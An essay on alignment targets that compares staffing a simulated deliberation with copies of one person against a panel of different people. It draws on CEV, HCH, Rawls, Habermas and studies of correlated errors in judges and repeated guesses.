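# Copies of One Person or a Panel of Different People: Staffing a Simulated Deliberation

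## Two ways to staff a simulated deliberation

A simulated deliberation is an imagined or computed process in which people think for a long time under good conditions and then report a conclusion. Several AI safety researchers have proposed using one to define the goal of a very powerful AI, which would try to bring about whatever the simulated people would conclude it should bring about. The people could be many copies of one person or different individuals, and this choice affects both how reliable the conclusion is and whose conclusion it is.

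### Why define a goal this way

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave what is still the usual argument against the obvious way to give an AI values, which is to write them down. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If programmers accurately transfer only ten of them into a machine, it will serve those ten and sacrifice the rest, for instance by taking away people's liberty to keep them safe. The programmers may also be mistaken about what is good. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the same proposal, illustrates this with the ancient Greeks, who might have told a powerful machine to maximise glorious deaths in battle. A list that looks sensible today could look just as mistaken in a few centuries.

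The alternative starts from the idea that helping someone can mean giving them what they would ask for if they knew more. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred needs to learn only one fact to ask for the right box, but a person asked what a good future would contain might need an education, a great deal of argument and many years to reach the answer they would give if they knew better. A simulated deliberation is a way to supply these in simulated form.

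The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general approach indirect normativity. It means specifying an AI's goal by a process that would work out the right values, instead of listing the values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts it as a formula. Let w be a possible world and U(w) the score that the AI should give it. Then:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

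The AI should pick the action a for which the expected value of U(w), given that it does a, is highest.

Nobody knows what U(w) is for any interesting w, but an estimate may be enough. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post on Christiano's version of the idea, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to compute exactly. The prime number theorem gives a close estimate of that number without counting primes, and an AI could likewise estimate the outcome of a deliberation without running it. Some estimates would be easy, since hardly anyone who thought for a thousand years would end up wanting the Earth turned into paperclips.

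The word "I" in the formula is a problem here because reflection has to start in some mind, which already has habits, loyalties and blind spots. On a factual question, whose answer does not depend on what the deliberators want, a poor choice of thinker makes the answer less accurate. A value question, about what is worth wanting or doing, may have no answer independent of the deliberators, and then a different thinker may simply mean a different answer. Even one person is not a fixed starting point. Yudkowsky imagines educating Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, until he could write an AI's code himself, and expects that different possible futures of Fred would probably produce different AIs. If one man can reach different answers, two people surely can. Referring the matter to everybody does not avoid the problem either, as Yudkowsky concedes: "The decision to hand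 decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Four proposals

Yudkowsky's own answer was to include everyone. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI acts where the resulting wishes agree and leaves options open where they diverge. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement to steer towards one particular future than to rule one out.

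The phrase about growing up together matters for staffing because Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate each person as though they made all their decisions "alone in a padded cell". People change by dealing with other people, and Yudkowsky thought that some of those social forces make them nicer. So a CEV calculation has to model people's interactions as well as the individuals, which makes it a very large deliberation. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first process that could replace itself with a better one, and noted in the essay that parts of it had gone out of date within two days. Arbital advises against trying CEV with the first advanced AI anyone builds.

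Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone are mostly about fairness. The programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a bigger vote than anybody else. Arbital adds an argument about what people could agree on beforehand. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and not Bob's, and she needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. They have a reason to back her only if they expect her wishes to end up closer to theirs than Bob's would, and if they care about that, they may as well ask for their own wishes to count too. Such a negotiation naturally ends with everyone included. This seems a good argument about legitimacy, but it gives no reason to think that billions of people would make fewer mistakes than one.

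Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, started instead with a single person. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) offered what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though Christiano did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The proposal has two parts, which Christiano separated in a later forum thread, *What is paul-boxing?*. The first specifies the person by recording what they see and hear and what they say and do, then taking the simplest model that fits the record. The second concerns what the modelled person would do in a favourable environment, with a powerful computer and plenty of time. In the version that *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes, the person reflects for centuries and then states a utility function (a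 rule that scores every outcome), which the AI adopts.

The proposal is precise enough to allow specific objections, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* contains two that matter here. The first is that the choice of brain would be extremely controversial, and the natural remedy, simulating many brains and looking for a consensus, takes the design most of the way back to CEV. The second is that modelling decisions are implicitly moral decisions. For example, hunger makes people duller and less charitable, which may be a reason never to let the simulated person be hungry, but knowing what hunger is like is part of why people care about the hungry.

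Christiano's remarks in the thread suggest a partial answer to the first objection. Instead of settling morality for everybody, the modelled person could choose an instruction such as doing whatever people want, and asking them when the time comes. The person would then need only enough decency and care to pass the question on, rather than the wisdom to answer it. One person would still decide whether to pass it on. However, the design isn't limited to one person, because someone with a powerful enough computer could use it to simulate helpers.

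In 2016 Christiano described a recursive scheme called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person called Hugh answers questions and can consult a machine, which answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Suppose somebody asks Hugh whether a fishing treaty is fair. Hugh might ask one copy of himself what the treaty would do to coastal towns and another what fairness requires between rich and poor countries, and each copy could split its question again. If every copy asks five questions and the splitting stops after four levels, the tree holds 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 Hughs. With an hour each, they think for 781 hours in total, though no Hugh thinks for more than one. This differs from giving one person a month to think, because a line of thought survives in the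 tree only if a copy can write it down for the copy above. In a variant called strong HCH, the copies may also talk to one another directly and share a written memory.

In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's "ghost civilizations", from 2021, the deliberator chooses the staff. Carlsmith begins with a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, has unlimited patience, and can rewind events to see how they would have gone otherwise. The ghost is alone, makes no copies, and is not much cleverer than Carlsmith, who trusts it partly for that reason. He then lets the ghost copy itself, bring in any actual or possible human, create new creatures, and build a parliament or a whole civilization. A crowd of copies might watch over one that is trying out a dangerous idea. When the ghost has done as much of this as it likes, it reports what it values.

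Carlsmith does not treat the report as defining what is good for him. He wonders how far two such civilizations would diverge after starting from almost the same place, and he trusts the ghosts less as they become stranger. He also sees no natural point at which to stop adding safeguards. If ten copies should check every step, why not a hundred? He treats the ghosts as advisers he is free to ignore. A person can treat an imaginary council that way, but anyone who writes an AI's goal has to specify a group and a stopping point.

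### What separates copies from a panel

A copy is a simulation that starts with the mind of one individual, called the template person, and may then diverge from it. A parliament of copies is a deliberating group made up entirely of copies of the same template person, while a panel of different people is made up of distinct individuals. HCH is close to a pure parliament of copies, and CEV is in effect a panel with everyone on it. Christiano's 2012 proposal starts with the template person as its only member. Carlsmith's ghost could assemble either kind of group, or a mixture, but one person's judgment decides who gets in.

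If a thousand copies of one person start from the same state, in identical rooms, with the same question and no randomness, they will think the same thoughts and return the same answer, right or wrong. They cannot usefully argue, because no copy has an objection that the others lack. They cannot divide the work until someone gives them different pieces of it, and from then on their circumstances differ. Whatever a parliament of copies gains over a single copy must therefore come from differences that the designer introduces or permits. One copy might start rested and another tired. One might attack a plan that another defends, or read documents that the others have not seen. HCH relies on differences like these, since each Hugh receives a different question.

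Such differences probably will not remove the template person's own faults. If she has never understood compound growth, or cannot take some group of people seriously, her copies will tend to share the fault whatever their roles. Their errors may therefore be highly correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Copies also have advantages. They begin with the same motives, so a copy has little reason at the outset to mislead another to serve a rival cause. They know each other's vocabulary and habits. The designer also has only one mind to specify, which is much less work, and nobody can yet specify even one.

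Different people bring differences that a designer doesn't have to invent, including some that no designer would have thought of. A nurse and an economist will notice different things in the same proposal. But someone has to choose the nurse and the economist, and they may want different outcomes, so an argument from either could reflect what she knows or what she wants. They also need rules for reaching a decision, and the rules can go badly wrong. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's point about a bargaining rule that makes a randomly chosen member dictator if talks fail. If 1% of the members wanted to ruin things for everyone else, and ruin were a hundred times as bad as success is good, that 1% could extort the whole future from the rest. A parliament of copies is exposed to this risk mainly through the person copied, but that exposure is total because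 every member is a copy of that person.

Including all of humanity removes most of the selection problem but makes the other problems as large as possible. Some selection also remains. Yudkowsky, for example, would start with the people now alive and let their extrapolated majority decide whether chimpanzees should count in the next round.

Nobody can yet build both groups and compare them. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a computer could not simulate an individual human brain so well that it behaved just like the original. But they describe this as far off, because the relevant processes range from single molecules to electric fields across the whole brain, and from less than a millisecond to years. The evidence therefore has to come from substitutes. Psychologists can ask one person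 the same question twice, though she may remember her first answer. Identical twins share their genes and usually a childhood, but they have different minds. Committees bring together real people who disagree, but they meet for days, while a simulated deliberation might run for centuries. Language models come closest in one respect, since anyone with the weights can start a thousand runs from exactly the same state and vary only the instructions. However, these are copies of a model, and it is unclear how well their mistakes predict those of a copied person.

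## What the disagreement is for

Before choosing between copies of one person and a panel of different people, a designer has to decide why the members should disagree, because the case for different people depends on the answer. One reason is to catch errors, since a member who sees things differently may notice a mistake the others missed. Another is to represent people, so that the conclusion takes account of everyone with a stake in it.

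### One dam, two questions

Suppose a government plans to dam a valley to supply a city with electricity. The plan raises a factual question, whether the dam would survive the worst flood in a thousand years, and a value question, whether the city's need for power justifies flooding the homes of the 400 people in the valley.

Suppose the person being copied is an engineer. If she misreads the rainfall record, her copies may well misread it too, so a hydrologist who trained elsewhere would be useful on the flood question. But the designer wants the hydrologist only because her mistakes differ from the engineer's. A copy of the engineer with better rainfall data would do just as well if it caught the same error. The designer would include a resident of the valley only if she knew something relevant, such as how high the river rose in her grandmother's time.

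The resident has a claim to take part in the value question even if she never corrects anyone, because the home is hers. A copy of the engineer could study her letters and argue her case, perhaps better than she would, but it would still weigh that case by the engineer's values.

Unanimity is also evidence of different things on the two questions. If a thousand copies of the engineer agree that the dam will hold, their agreement is weak evidence that it will, because they may all be making the same mistake. If they agree that the city should have its power, that is fairly good evidence of what the engineer values, but hardly any evidence of what the residents would accept.

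The questions don't separate completely, because whether families do well after resettlement is a factual matter that bears on the value question. Some philosophers also think value questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anybody wants. If they are right, a panel can catch moral errors much as it catches errors about rainfall, and the designer should look for members with moral insight. She might still want to include the residents, because people can reasonably object to a decision about their homes that they had no part in, even if the decision is correct.

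### Rawls and the person chosen at random

The best-known argument that one person can stand in for many is in the political philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls proposed that a society's basic institutions should follow the principles people would agree on in a fair starting situation, which he called the "original position". The parties choose these principles behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, generation or idea of a good life, or even whether they are optimists or dislike risk.

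Rawls wanted the veil because people who know their own circumstances can exploit them. He discusses a case from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite in which Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, have to divide the evenings for playing. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke would rather neither play. Matthew can therefore threaten to play at the same time as Luke. Braithwaite's method gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17, and Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong.

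Behind the veil nobody can make such a threat, because nobody knows which principles would favour them. The parties are also equally rational and similarly placed, so the same arguments convince them all, and if one prefers a conception of justice after due reflection, they all do. Rawls concludes that we can view the agreement from the standpoint of "one person selected at random". He imagines a referee who carries proposals between the parties and forbids coalitions, but points out that the parties don't need a referee.

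This argument supports a parliament of copies only if the engineer can set aside everything that distinguishes her from other people, so that her copies can stand in for everyone. Rawls makes his parties alike by taking away their knowledge of what distinguishes them, but copying the engineer preserves her profession, her religion and her attitude to risk. Rawls thinks that anyone can enter the original position by reasoning within its restrictions, and he requires that it make no difference who does so. Yet a cautious person who has forgotten that she is cautious may still reason cautiously. To find out whether it makes a difference who does the reasoning, a designer would have to run the same restricted deliberation with a panel of different people and compare their answers.

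If one person can do the reasoning, it is not obvious why Rawls needed an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that he wanted principles that free and equal people could all accept despite holding different religious and moral views and recognising no common authority. The political philosopher Michael Sandel replied that the veil leaves nobody to agree with, because parties who cannot differ are discovering a view they already share rather than making a contract. An older edition of the entry grants the premise, saying that behind the veil "the plurality of interested parties disappears".

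Rawls can accept this because he meant the agreement as a thought experiment for working out what people's existing convictions about justice commit them to, and not as something that would bind anyone. That defence helps the designer of a simulated deliberation less, because a powerful AI would carry out the deliberation's conclusion. The residents of the valley would have to live with the result whether or not they shared the convictions that went into it.

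Sandel and others also doubted that anyone could choose principles without knowing their own deepest purposes. The usual answer, according to the encyclopedia, is that people can choose sensibly if they know what almost any purpose requires, such as liberties, opportunities, income and self-respect. This seems a reasonable way to choose a constitution. But choosing an AI's goal may also require deciding which purposes are worth pursuing, and for that the parties would need the knowledge they lack.

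### Why others would keep the plurality

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defends the principle that a norm is valid only if it could win the agreement of everyone concerned as participants in a practical discourse, an argument in which people try to convince one another with reasons (Habermas 1998). He holds that one person's careful guess at what the others could accept cannot replace this discourse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out some of the rules. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce new ones, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them.

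A parliament of copies of the engineer breaks the first of these rules, since the residents cannot take part. If a copy is wrong about a resident's needs, no resident is there to correct it. A panel with an accurate simulation of every affected person would come much closer to following the rule, but it isn't clear whether that would satisfy Habermas. His principle concerns what people could agree to, which seems to leave room for a simulation, but he also wants real individuals to do the arguing. His theory has this difficulty even without simulations, because no actual discussion includes everyone or meets ideal conditions.

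Another criticism concerns how people see a problem rather than what they stand to gain. Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014), in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance*, argue that the veil removes disagreement due to self-interest but leaves deeper moral disagreement in place, though in a different form. For example, two people might not know whether they live in the valley or the city. One sees the dam as a question of compensation and asks how much money would make up for a lost house. The other sees a village with its graveyard and thinks money is the wrong kind of thing to offer. Neither is arguing for her own advantage, so hiding their interests doesn't resolve their disagreement.

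The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* reports a stronger conclusion from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, that parties will settle on a single answer only if the theorist makes them implausibly abstract. Parties who resemble real people might agree that several arrangements are better than none but rank them differently. Rawls said that the bargaining problem would be "hopelessly complicated" without the restrictions on knowledge. Gaus replies, in effect, that those restrictions remove the disagreement that people wanted a social contract to deal with.

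Gaus and Ryan Muldoon also argue for a panel of different people on grounds of accuracy. Rawls's method assumes that a single standpoint can contain all the information needed to find good rules, and they see no reason to think one can. If people notice different features of a problem, a group that divides up the thinking may find better rules than anyone reasoning from a single standpoint. This is a reason to prefer a panel even when nobody needs representing. But the argument concerns how well rules achieve given aims, such as liberty, equality and welfare, so it doesn't help a designer decide whose aims to use when the members want different things.

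### When one person's copies disagree about values

On a value question, copies of one person may disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Carlsmith argues for this possibility in the essay where he imagines the ghost civilizations. He examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value, and objects that no particular way of idealising someone has special authority.

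He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose code contains an instruction to maximise paperclips. A programmer could make Clippy cleverer and then check that the instruction was still there. A human mind instead contains a tangle of wishes, habits and principles that partly conflict. The idealisation has to turn this tangle into definite values, so there are no original definite values to check the process against.

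Full information is not enough, because a person who knew every fact would still have to decide how to weigh an elegant principle against a strong intuition that conflicts with it, and the order in which she learned the facts might affect her decision. If the designer uses the method of reflection she favours now, she may be torn between several, and the choice would put her present opinions about reflection beyond correction. If the designer instead uses the method she would favour after reflection, the definition is circular and far too many methods qualify, since even someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

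Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose an altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. Should her idealised self read it? The change would look like brainwashing to her before she read the book and like insight afterwards, and it is hard to see what further fact could show which description is right.

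He allows that different methods might all lead to much the same place, but he treats this as an empirical question and guesses that individuals are fairly sensitive to where they start. If he is right, disagreement among copies may show that the template person's values are indeterminate on the point. In that case, averaging the copies' answers would not help, because averaging only corrects for noise.

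On the flood question, a simple model of copy *i*'s estimate of the peak water level is:

x_i = t + b + e_i

Here t is the true level, b is an error that all the copies share, and e_i is copy i's own slip. If the slips are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of s, then averaging n copies reduces the part of the error due to slips to s/√n. If s is about 50 centimetres, averaging a hundred copies reduces that part to about 5 centimetres. The shared error b does not shrink, but the average is at least an estimate of the true level.

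Now ask the copies how much weight, from 0 to 1, the residents' attachment to their homes should get against the city's gain. Suppose that copies who read the villagers' memoirs first end up at 0.8, and copies who read a history of poverty in the city first end up at 0.2. Both groups go on to read everything, and neither moves. If a share p of the copies starts with the memoirs, the average is:

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

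The average depends on how many copies the designer starts on each book. If half start on each, it is 0.5, a weight that no copy accepts. If nine-tenths start on the memoirs, it is 0.74. Running a million copies instead of a hundred would not bring the average closer to the engineer's true view, because we are supposing that she doesn't have one.

It won't always be easy to tell whether a disagreement comes from a slip or from indeterminacy. Slips should mostly disappear once the copies have shared their evidence and checked each other's reasoning, so a disagreement that survives this is more likely to come from indeterminacy. But copies who come to agree after talking may only have followed whichever of them argued most persuasively.

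The spread of answers is still useful. Carlsmith says that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if those selves disagree about much else. Similarly, nearly all the engineer's copies might refuse to flood the valley before the residents had left. A designer could act on that and treat the weight as open between 0.2 and 0.8. Carlsmith thinks a person has to settle such matters by choosing, because there may be nothing to discover. If so, the engineer has less of a claim to settle this one alone, since her values don't favour one answer over another.

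### One person, a small group or everyone

People have had a similar argument for years about whose wishes an AI should extrapolate. Coherent extrapolated volition uses the wishes of all humanity. Critics have proposed using those of one trusted person, the team that builds the AI, or a distinguished group such as Nobel laureates.

Their main argument is that a like-minded group agrees more easily. Any method for combining people's wishes needs a threshold for how much agreement is enough. If the threshold is near-unanimity, a minority who believe that death is good for people could stop the AI from curing ageing. If it is only a large majority, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%. With billions of people, a designer may face both problems on different questions. A small group with similar values would have fewer conflicts to resolve, so the exact threshold would matter less. It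 would also be far easier to model than eight billion people, some of whom would refuse to let anyone record their minds.

But a group can agree easily because the people who would have objected are not in it. On factual questions, similar members are also more likely to share a mistake. Nobel laureates illustrate the problem. Scientific prizes reward discoveries, not concern for strangers, and the extrapolation should supply extra knowledge anyway. Using one person does not remove conflict either, because an individual has competing motives, as the engineer's copies showed.

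Supporters of a small group often add that decent members would want good things for everyone, so outsiders would lose little. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the small group is safer. Choosing the group makes the outcome safer only if its extrapolated wishes would differ from humanity's, and in that case some outsiders lose something. Anyone tempted by the argument might also ask how many of their own present values they expect humanity to reject on reflection. A person who expects strangers to give up their values but expects to keep all of her own is probably too sure of herself.

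The strongest argument for including everyone is legitimacy. When the AI takes its goal from a small group, everyone else's interests count only as far as the group's members care about them. But including people does not guarantee their safety. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay on AIs that take their goals from groups, considers a voting rule that always picks any option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If 51% of people agreed about everything and mildly preferred that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible, the AI would do it. In ordinary politics, majorities hold back partly because oppressing half the country is difficult and could start a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove these deterrents.

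Adding up scores instead of counting votes also goes wrong. The scores need a common scale, or anyone could win by writing down bigger numbers. One method rescales each person's scores to have the same variance. In the essay's example, Bob gives the top score to one option and the bottom score to all the rest. With N options, rescaling puts his favourite about √N standard deviations above everything else. For a person whose scores are spread evenly, the best and worst options are only √12, or about 3.5, standard deviations apart. If eight billion such people all put Bob's favourite last and share a different favourite, their combined scores put it about 28 billion standard deviations ahead of Bob's. Bob still wins once there are 10^21 options, and an AI choosing between possible futures would have far more than that.

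*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* traces such cases to a common cause. An ordinary person, whom the essay calls Steve, has most reason to care about the AI's goals for him, since a clever AI will get around other constraints. If the AI serves a group, he has no meaningful influence over those goals. This is a good objection to a universal panel, but it does not support a small one, because Steve has even less influence over an AI that takes its goal from a group he isn't in, and none over one that follows the engineer's copies. If representation is the purpose, he needs both a place in the group and some protection that the other members cannot vote away.

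### Votes for copies

If the disagreement is meant to catch errors, each extra copy of a person should add voting weight only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the others. A thousand copies who have all misread the same rainfall record should get hardly more weight than one.

If the purpose is to represent people, extra copies represent nobody new. Suppose a panel has 1,000 members and one of them makes 1,000 copies of herself. If every copy can vote, she controls 1,001 of the 2,000 votes and no longer needs to persuade anyone. The other members could foresee this and would copy themselves too, and whoever had the most computers would win.

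The obvious remedy is to give each original person one vote, which her copies could agree to cast as a block or divide between them. If 60 of the engineer's 100 copies favour the residents and 40 favour the city, a divided vote would give 0.6 to the residents and 0.4 to the city. Dividing the vote has the advantage of recording where her values are unsettled, although the split may again depend on how the designer started the copies.

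A copy that has changed is a harder case. After two centuries of simulated life, it might have friends, projects and convictions that the template person would not recognise. It would be strange to count it as only a fraction of her when identical twins each get a full vote. But if copies earn a vote by becoming different enough, people will make copies that differ just enough to qualify and still vote as their makers want. One could require that creating a new voter be as slow, expensive and unpredictable as bringing up a child, though that would be difficult to arrange in a simulation, where two centuries might pass in an afternoon. It seems safer to fix the number of votes before the deliberation starts. Copies that have grown into separate people could still have a say in how they are treated inside the simulation, without gaining extra votes on what happens outside it.

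## How much a second opinion from the same mind is worth

A designer who knows the typical size of each copy's errors and the correlation between any two copies' errors can calculate how much a thousand copies' agreement on a factual question is worth. The closest measurements of that correlation come from experiments in which people answered the same question more than once.

### The effective number of opinions

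Suppose N judges each estimate the peak level of a flood, and the group's answer is the average of their estimates. Over many such questions, each judge's errors average zero, so their variance v is the average squared error. The errors of any two judges have correlation r, so the product of their errors averages rv.

The error of the group's answer is the sum of the judges' errors divided by N. Squaring the sum gives N squared errors, which average v, and N(N − 1) products of two different judges' errors, which average rv. Dividing by N² gives:

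variance of the average = v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

The variance of the average is v/N when r is 0, so averaging ten judges gives a tenth of the variance of one, but it stays at v when r is 1, so extra judges don't reduce it. The variance can also be written as rv + (1 − r)v/N. The first term comes from the error the judges share, which averaging doesn't reduce, and the second comes from their separate errors, which it does.

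The effective number of opinions is how many fully independent judges would be as accurate as the actual group. To find it, divide v by the variance of the average:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/r. If the errors of copies correlate at 0.8, two copies are worth 1.11 independent opinions, ten are worth 1.22, and the limit is 1.25. At a correlation of 0.5, two are worth 1.33, ten are worth 1.82, and the limit is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such limits for information sources in general and called them "remarkably low".

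### Excellent copies against ordinary people

Different people also share errors, and they may be worse judges than the person a designer would choose to copy. Suppose an excellent judge has an error variance of 0.5 and her copies' errors correlate at 0.8. Suppose also that ordinary people have an error variance of 1 and that their errors correlate at 0.3 because they have read many of the same things. The average of N judgments then has a variance of 0.4 + 0.1/N for the copies and 0.3 + 0.7/N for the panel.

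| Members | Copies of the excellent judge | Panel of ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 7 | 0.414 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.405 | 0.335 |
| Very many | 0.400 | 0.300 |

The copies do better up to five members, the two groups tie at six, and the panel does better from seven on. The panel's typical error eventually becomes only about 13% smaller than the copies'.

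These numbers are invented, and fairly small changes to them reverse the result. In a very large group, only the shared part, rv, matters. The excellent judge's copies would beat this panel at every size if her error variance were below 0.375, or if the designer could get the correlation between copies below 0.6 without making any of them less accurate.

However, the correlation may be higher for a very good judge. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging a person's own answers helped for untrained participants. After twelve practice trials with feedback, people became much more accurate but gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging their own answers no longer helped, though averaging different people's answers still did. If the excellent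 judge's copies correlated at 0.95 instead of 0.8, the panel would outperform the copies with four or more members.

Lowering the correlation between copies also doesn't by itself make a group more accurate. Suppose a designer deprives the copies of sleep, and the variance of their separate errors rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Their total error variance rises to 0.8 and their correlation falls to 0.5, which raises the ceiling on the effective number from 1.25 to 2. But the shared variance, rv, is still 0.4, so a large group is no more accurate than before and a small one is less accurate. The effective number has risen only because the comparison is now with independent judges who are equally tired. A change to the copies helps a large group only if it reduces rv.

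### Majority votes

Deliberators may vote between options instead of averaging numbers. The best-known result about such votes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. If their votes are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

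Independence is hard to obtain, according to *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but their votes will still be correlated if they saw the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Copies of one person share their entire past up to the moment of copying.

Suppose each copy of the engineer has a 70% chance of being right on four-fifths of yes-or-no questions, but only a 20% chance on the other fifth, where a gap in her training misleads her. One copy is then right 60% of the time. A huge majority vote will be right on practically all of the ordinary questions and wrong on practically all of the misleading ones, so adding copies raises accuracy toward 80% but no further. This limit exists even though the correlation between the copies' errors is only one-sixth.

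The source of the correlation matters as well as its size. According to *A Model of Jury Decisions*, earlier models of dependent voters kept Condorcet's result, that very large juries are almost certain to be right, as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. The result held because each vote still responded directly to the facts. If all the jurors rely on one body of evidence and it is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. *Jury Theorems* argues that larger groups tend to be more reliable, though even huge ones are not infallible.

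Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared a panel of nine language models from seven families with Condorcet's ideal of independent judges. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored them on 1,000 items against the majority view of 100 human annotators. Although the models came from different developers, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the predicted 99.99%.

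### Asking the same person twice

An inner crowd is a set of judgments that one person makes and somebody then combines. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested the idea in 2008 with eight general-knowledge questions with percentage answers, such as what share of the world's airports is in the United States. One group of 255 people finished the questions and then, without warning, had to give a second, different guess to each. Another 173 gave theirs three weeks later.

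Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again*, after registering their methods and analysis in advance. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. For people who guessed again at once, the mean squared error was 555 for the first guess, 638 for the second and 508 for the average. For those who waited three weeks, it was 542, 610 and 447.

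The replication confirmed the main effect. Among 471 psychology students who guessed again immediately, the mean squared error was 589 for the first guess, 615 for the second and 541 for the average. Averaging thus reduced the typical error only slightly, from about 24.3 percentage points to 23.3. Among 140 students who waited three weeks, the mean squared errors were 517, 589 and 467.

The evidence that waiting helps was less clear. Steegen and colleagues found that the delay increased the benefit of averaging when they compared the average with the second guess, but not when they compared it with the first. The original data showed the opposite pattern. *Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy* (Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect in a small experiment in which 56 people estimated how many objects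 were on a screen. Averaging a person's two estimates helped only when other trials came between them, and averaging two people's estimates helped more.

The published errors also allow a rough estimate of r. The squared error of an average of two guesses is a quarter of the total of both squared errors and twice the product of the two errors. In the replication's immediate group, the product therefore averages (4 × 541 − 589 − 615)/2 = 480. Dividing by √(589 × 615), or about 602, gives a correlation of 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.69 for the students who waited three weeks, and about 0.7 and 0.55 for the two groups in the original study. Error here means the whole distance from the truth, including mistakes that nearly everybody makes, so different people's guesses would also be correlated by this measure.

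### A formula without a ceiling

Vul and Pashler found that the average of two immediate guesses from one person was as accurate as the average of guesses from 1.11 different people, so the second guess was worth about a tenth of another person's. When the second guess came three weeks later, the figure rose to 1.32, making that guess worth about a third of another person's.

It is tempting to apply the same rate to every further guess. If λ is the worth of each extra guess, then T guesses from one person are worth:

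1 + λ(T − 1) people

This expression has no upper limit. With λ at 0.11, a person who guessed 901 times would be as good as a crowd of 100. If the expression applied to copies, a designer could make up for any lack of variety by running more of them.

The correlation formula fits the same two results but gives very different values for large numbers of guesses. Setting 2/(1 + r) equal to 1.11 gives an r of 0.80, and setting it equal to 1.32 gives 0.52. However many guesses one person makes, they are then worth at most 1.25 people if made immediately and 1.94 if made three weeks apart. Two guesses per person are too few to tell the formulas apart, because each formula has one free number that can be set to match a single result.

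In *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, Rauhut and Lorenz (2011) showed that the formula without a ceiling has two implications, both of which seem unlikely. The first is that a person who guessed forever would arrive at the same average as an infinitely large crowd, so she could have no lasting bias of her own. The second is that one person's guesses vary more than the guesses of different people.

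Rauhut and Lorenz asked 144 people for five guesses in a row on questions about Switzerland, such as its population density. Each extra guess was worth 0.10 of another person's guess when the researchers averaged two guesses, and 0.05 when they averaged five. They estimate that averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.28 people. On some questions, averaging more guesses made the answer worse. Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that people may have convinced themselves that their first answer was right, or may have made wilder guesses later on.

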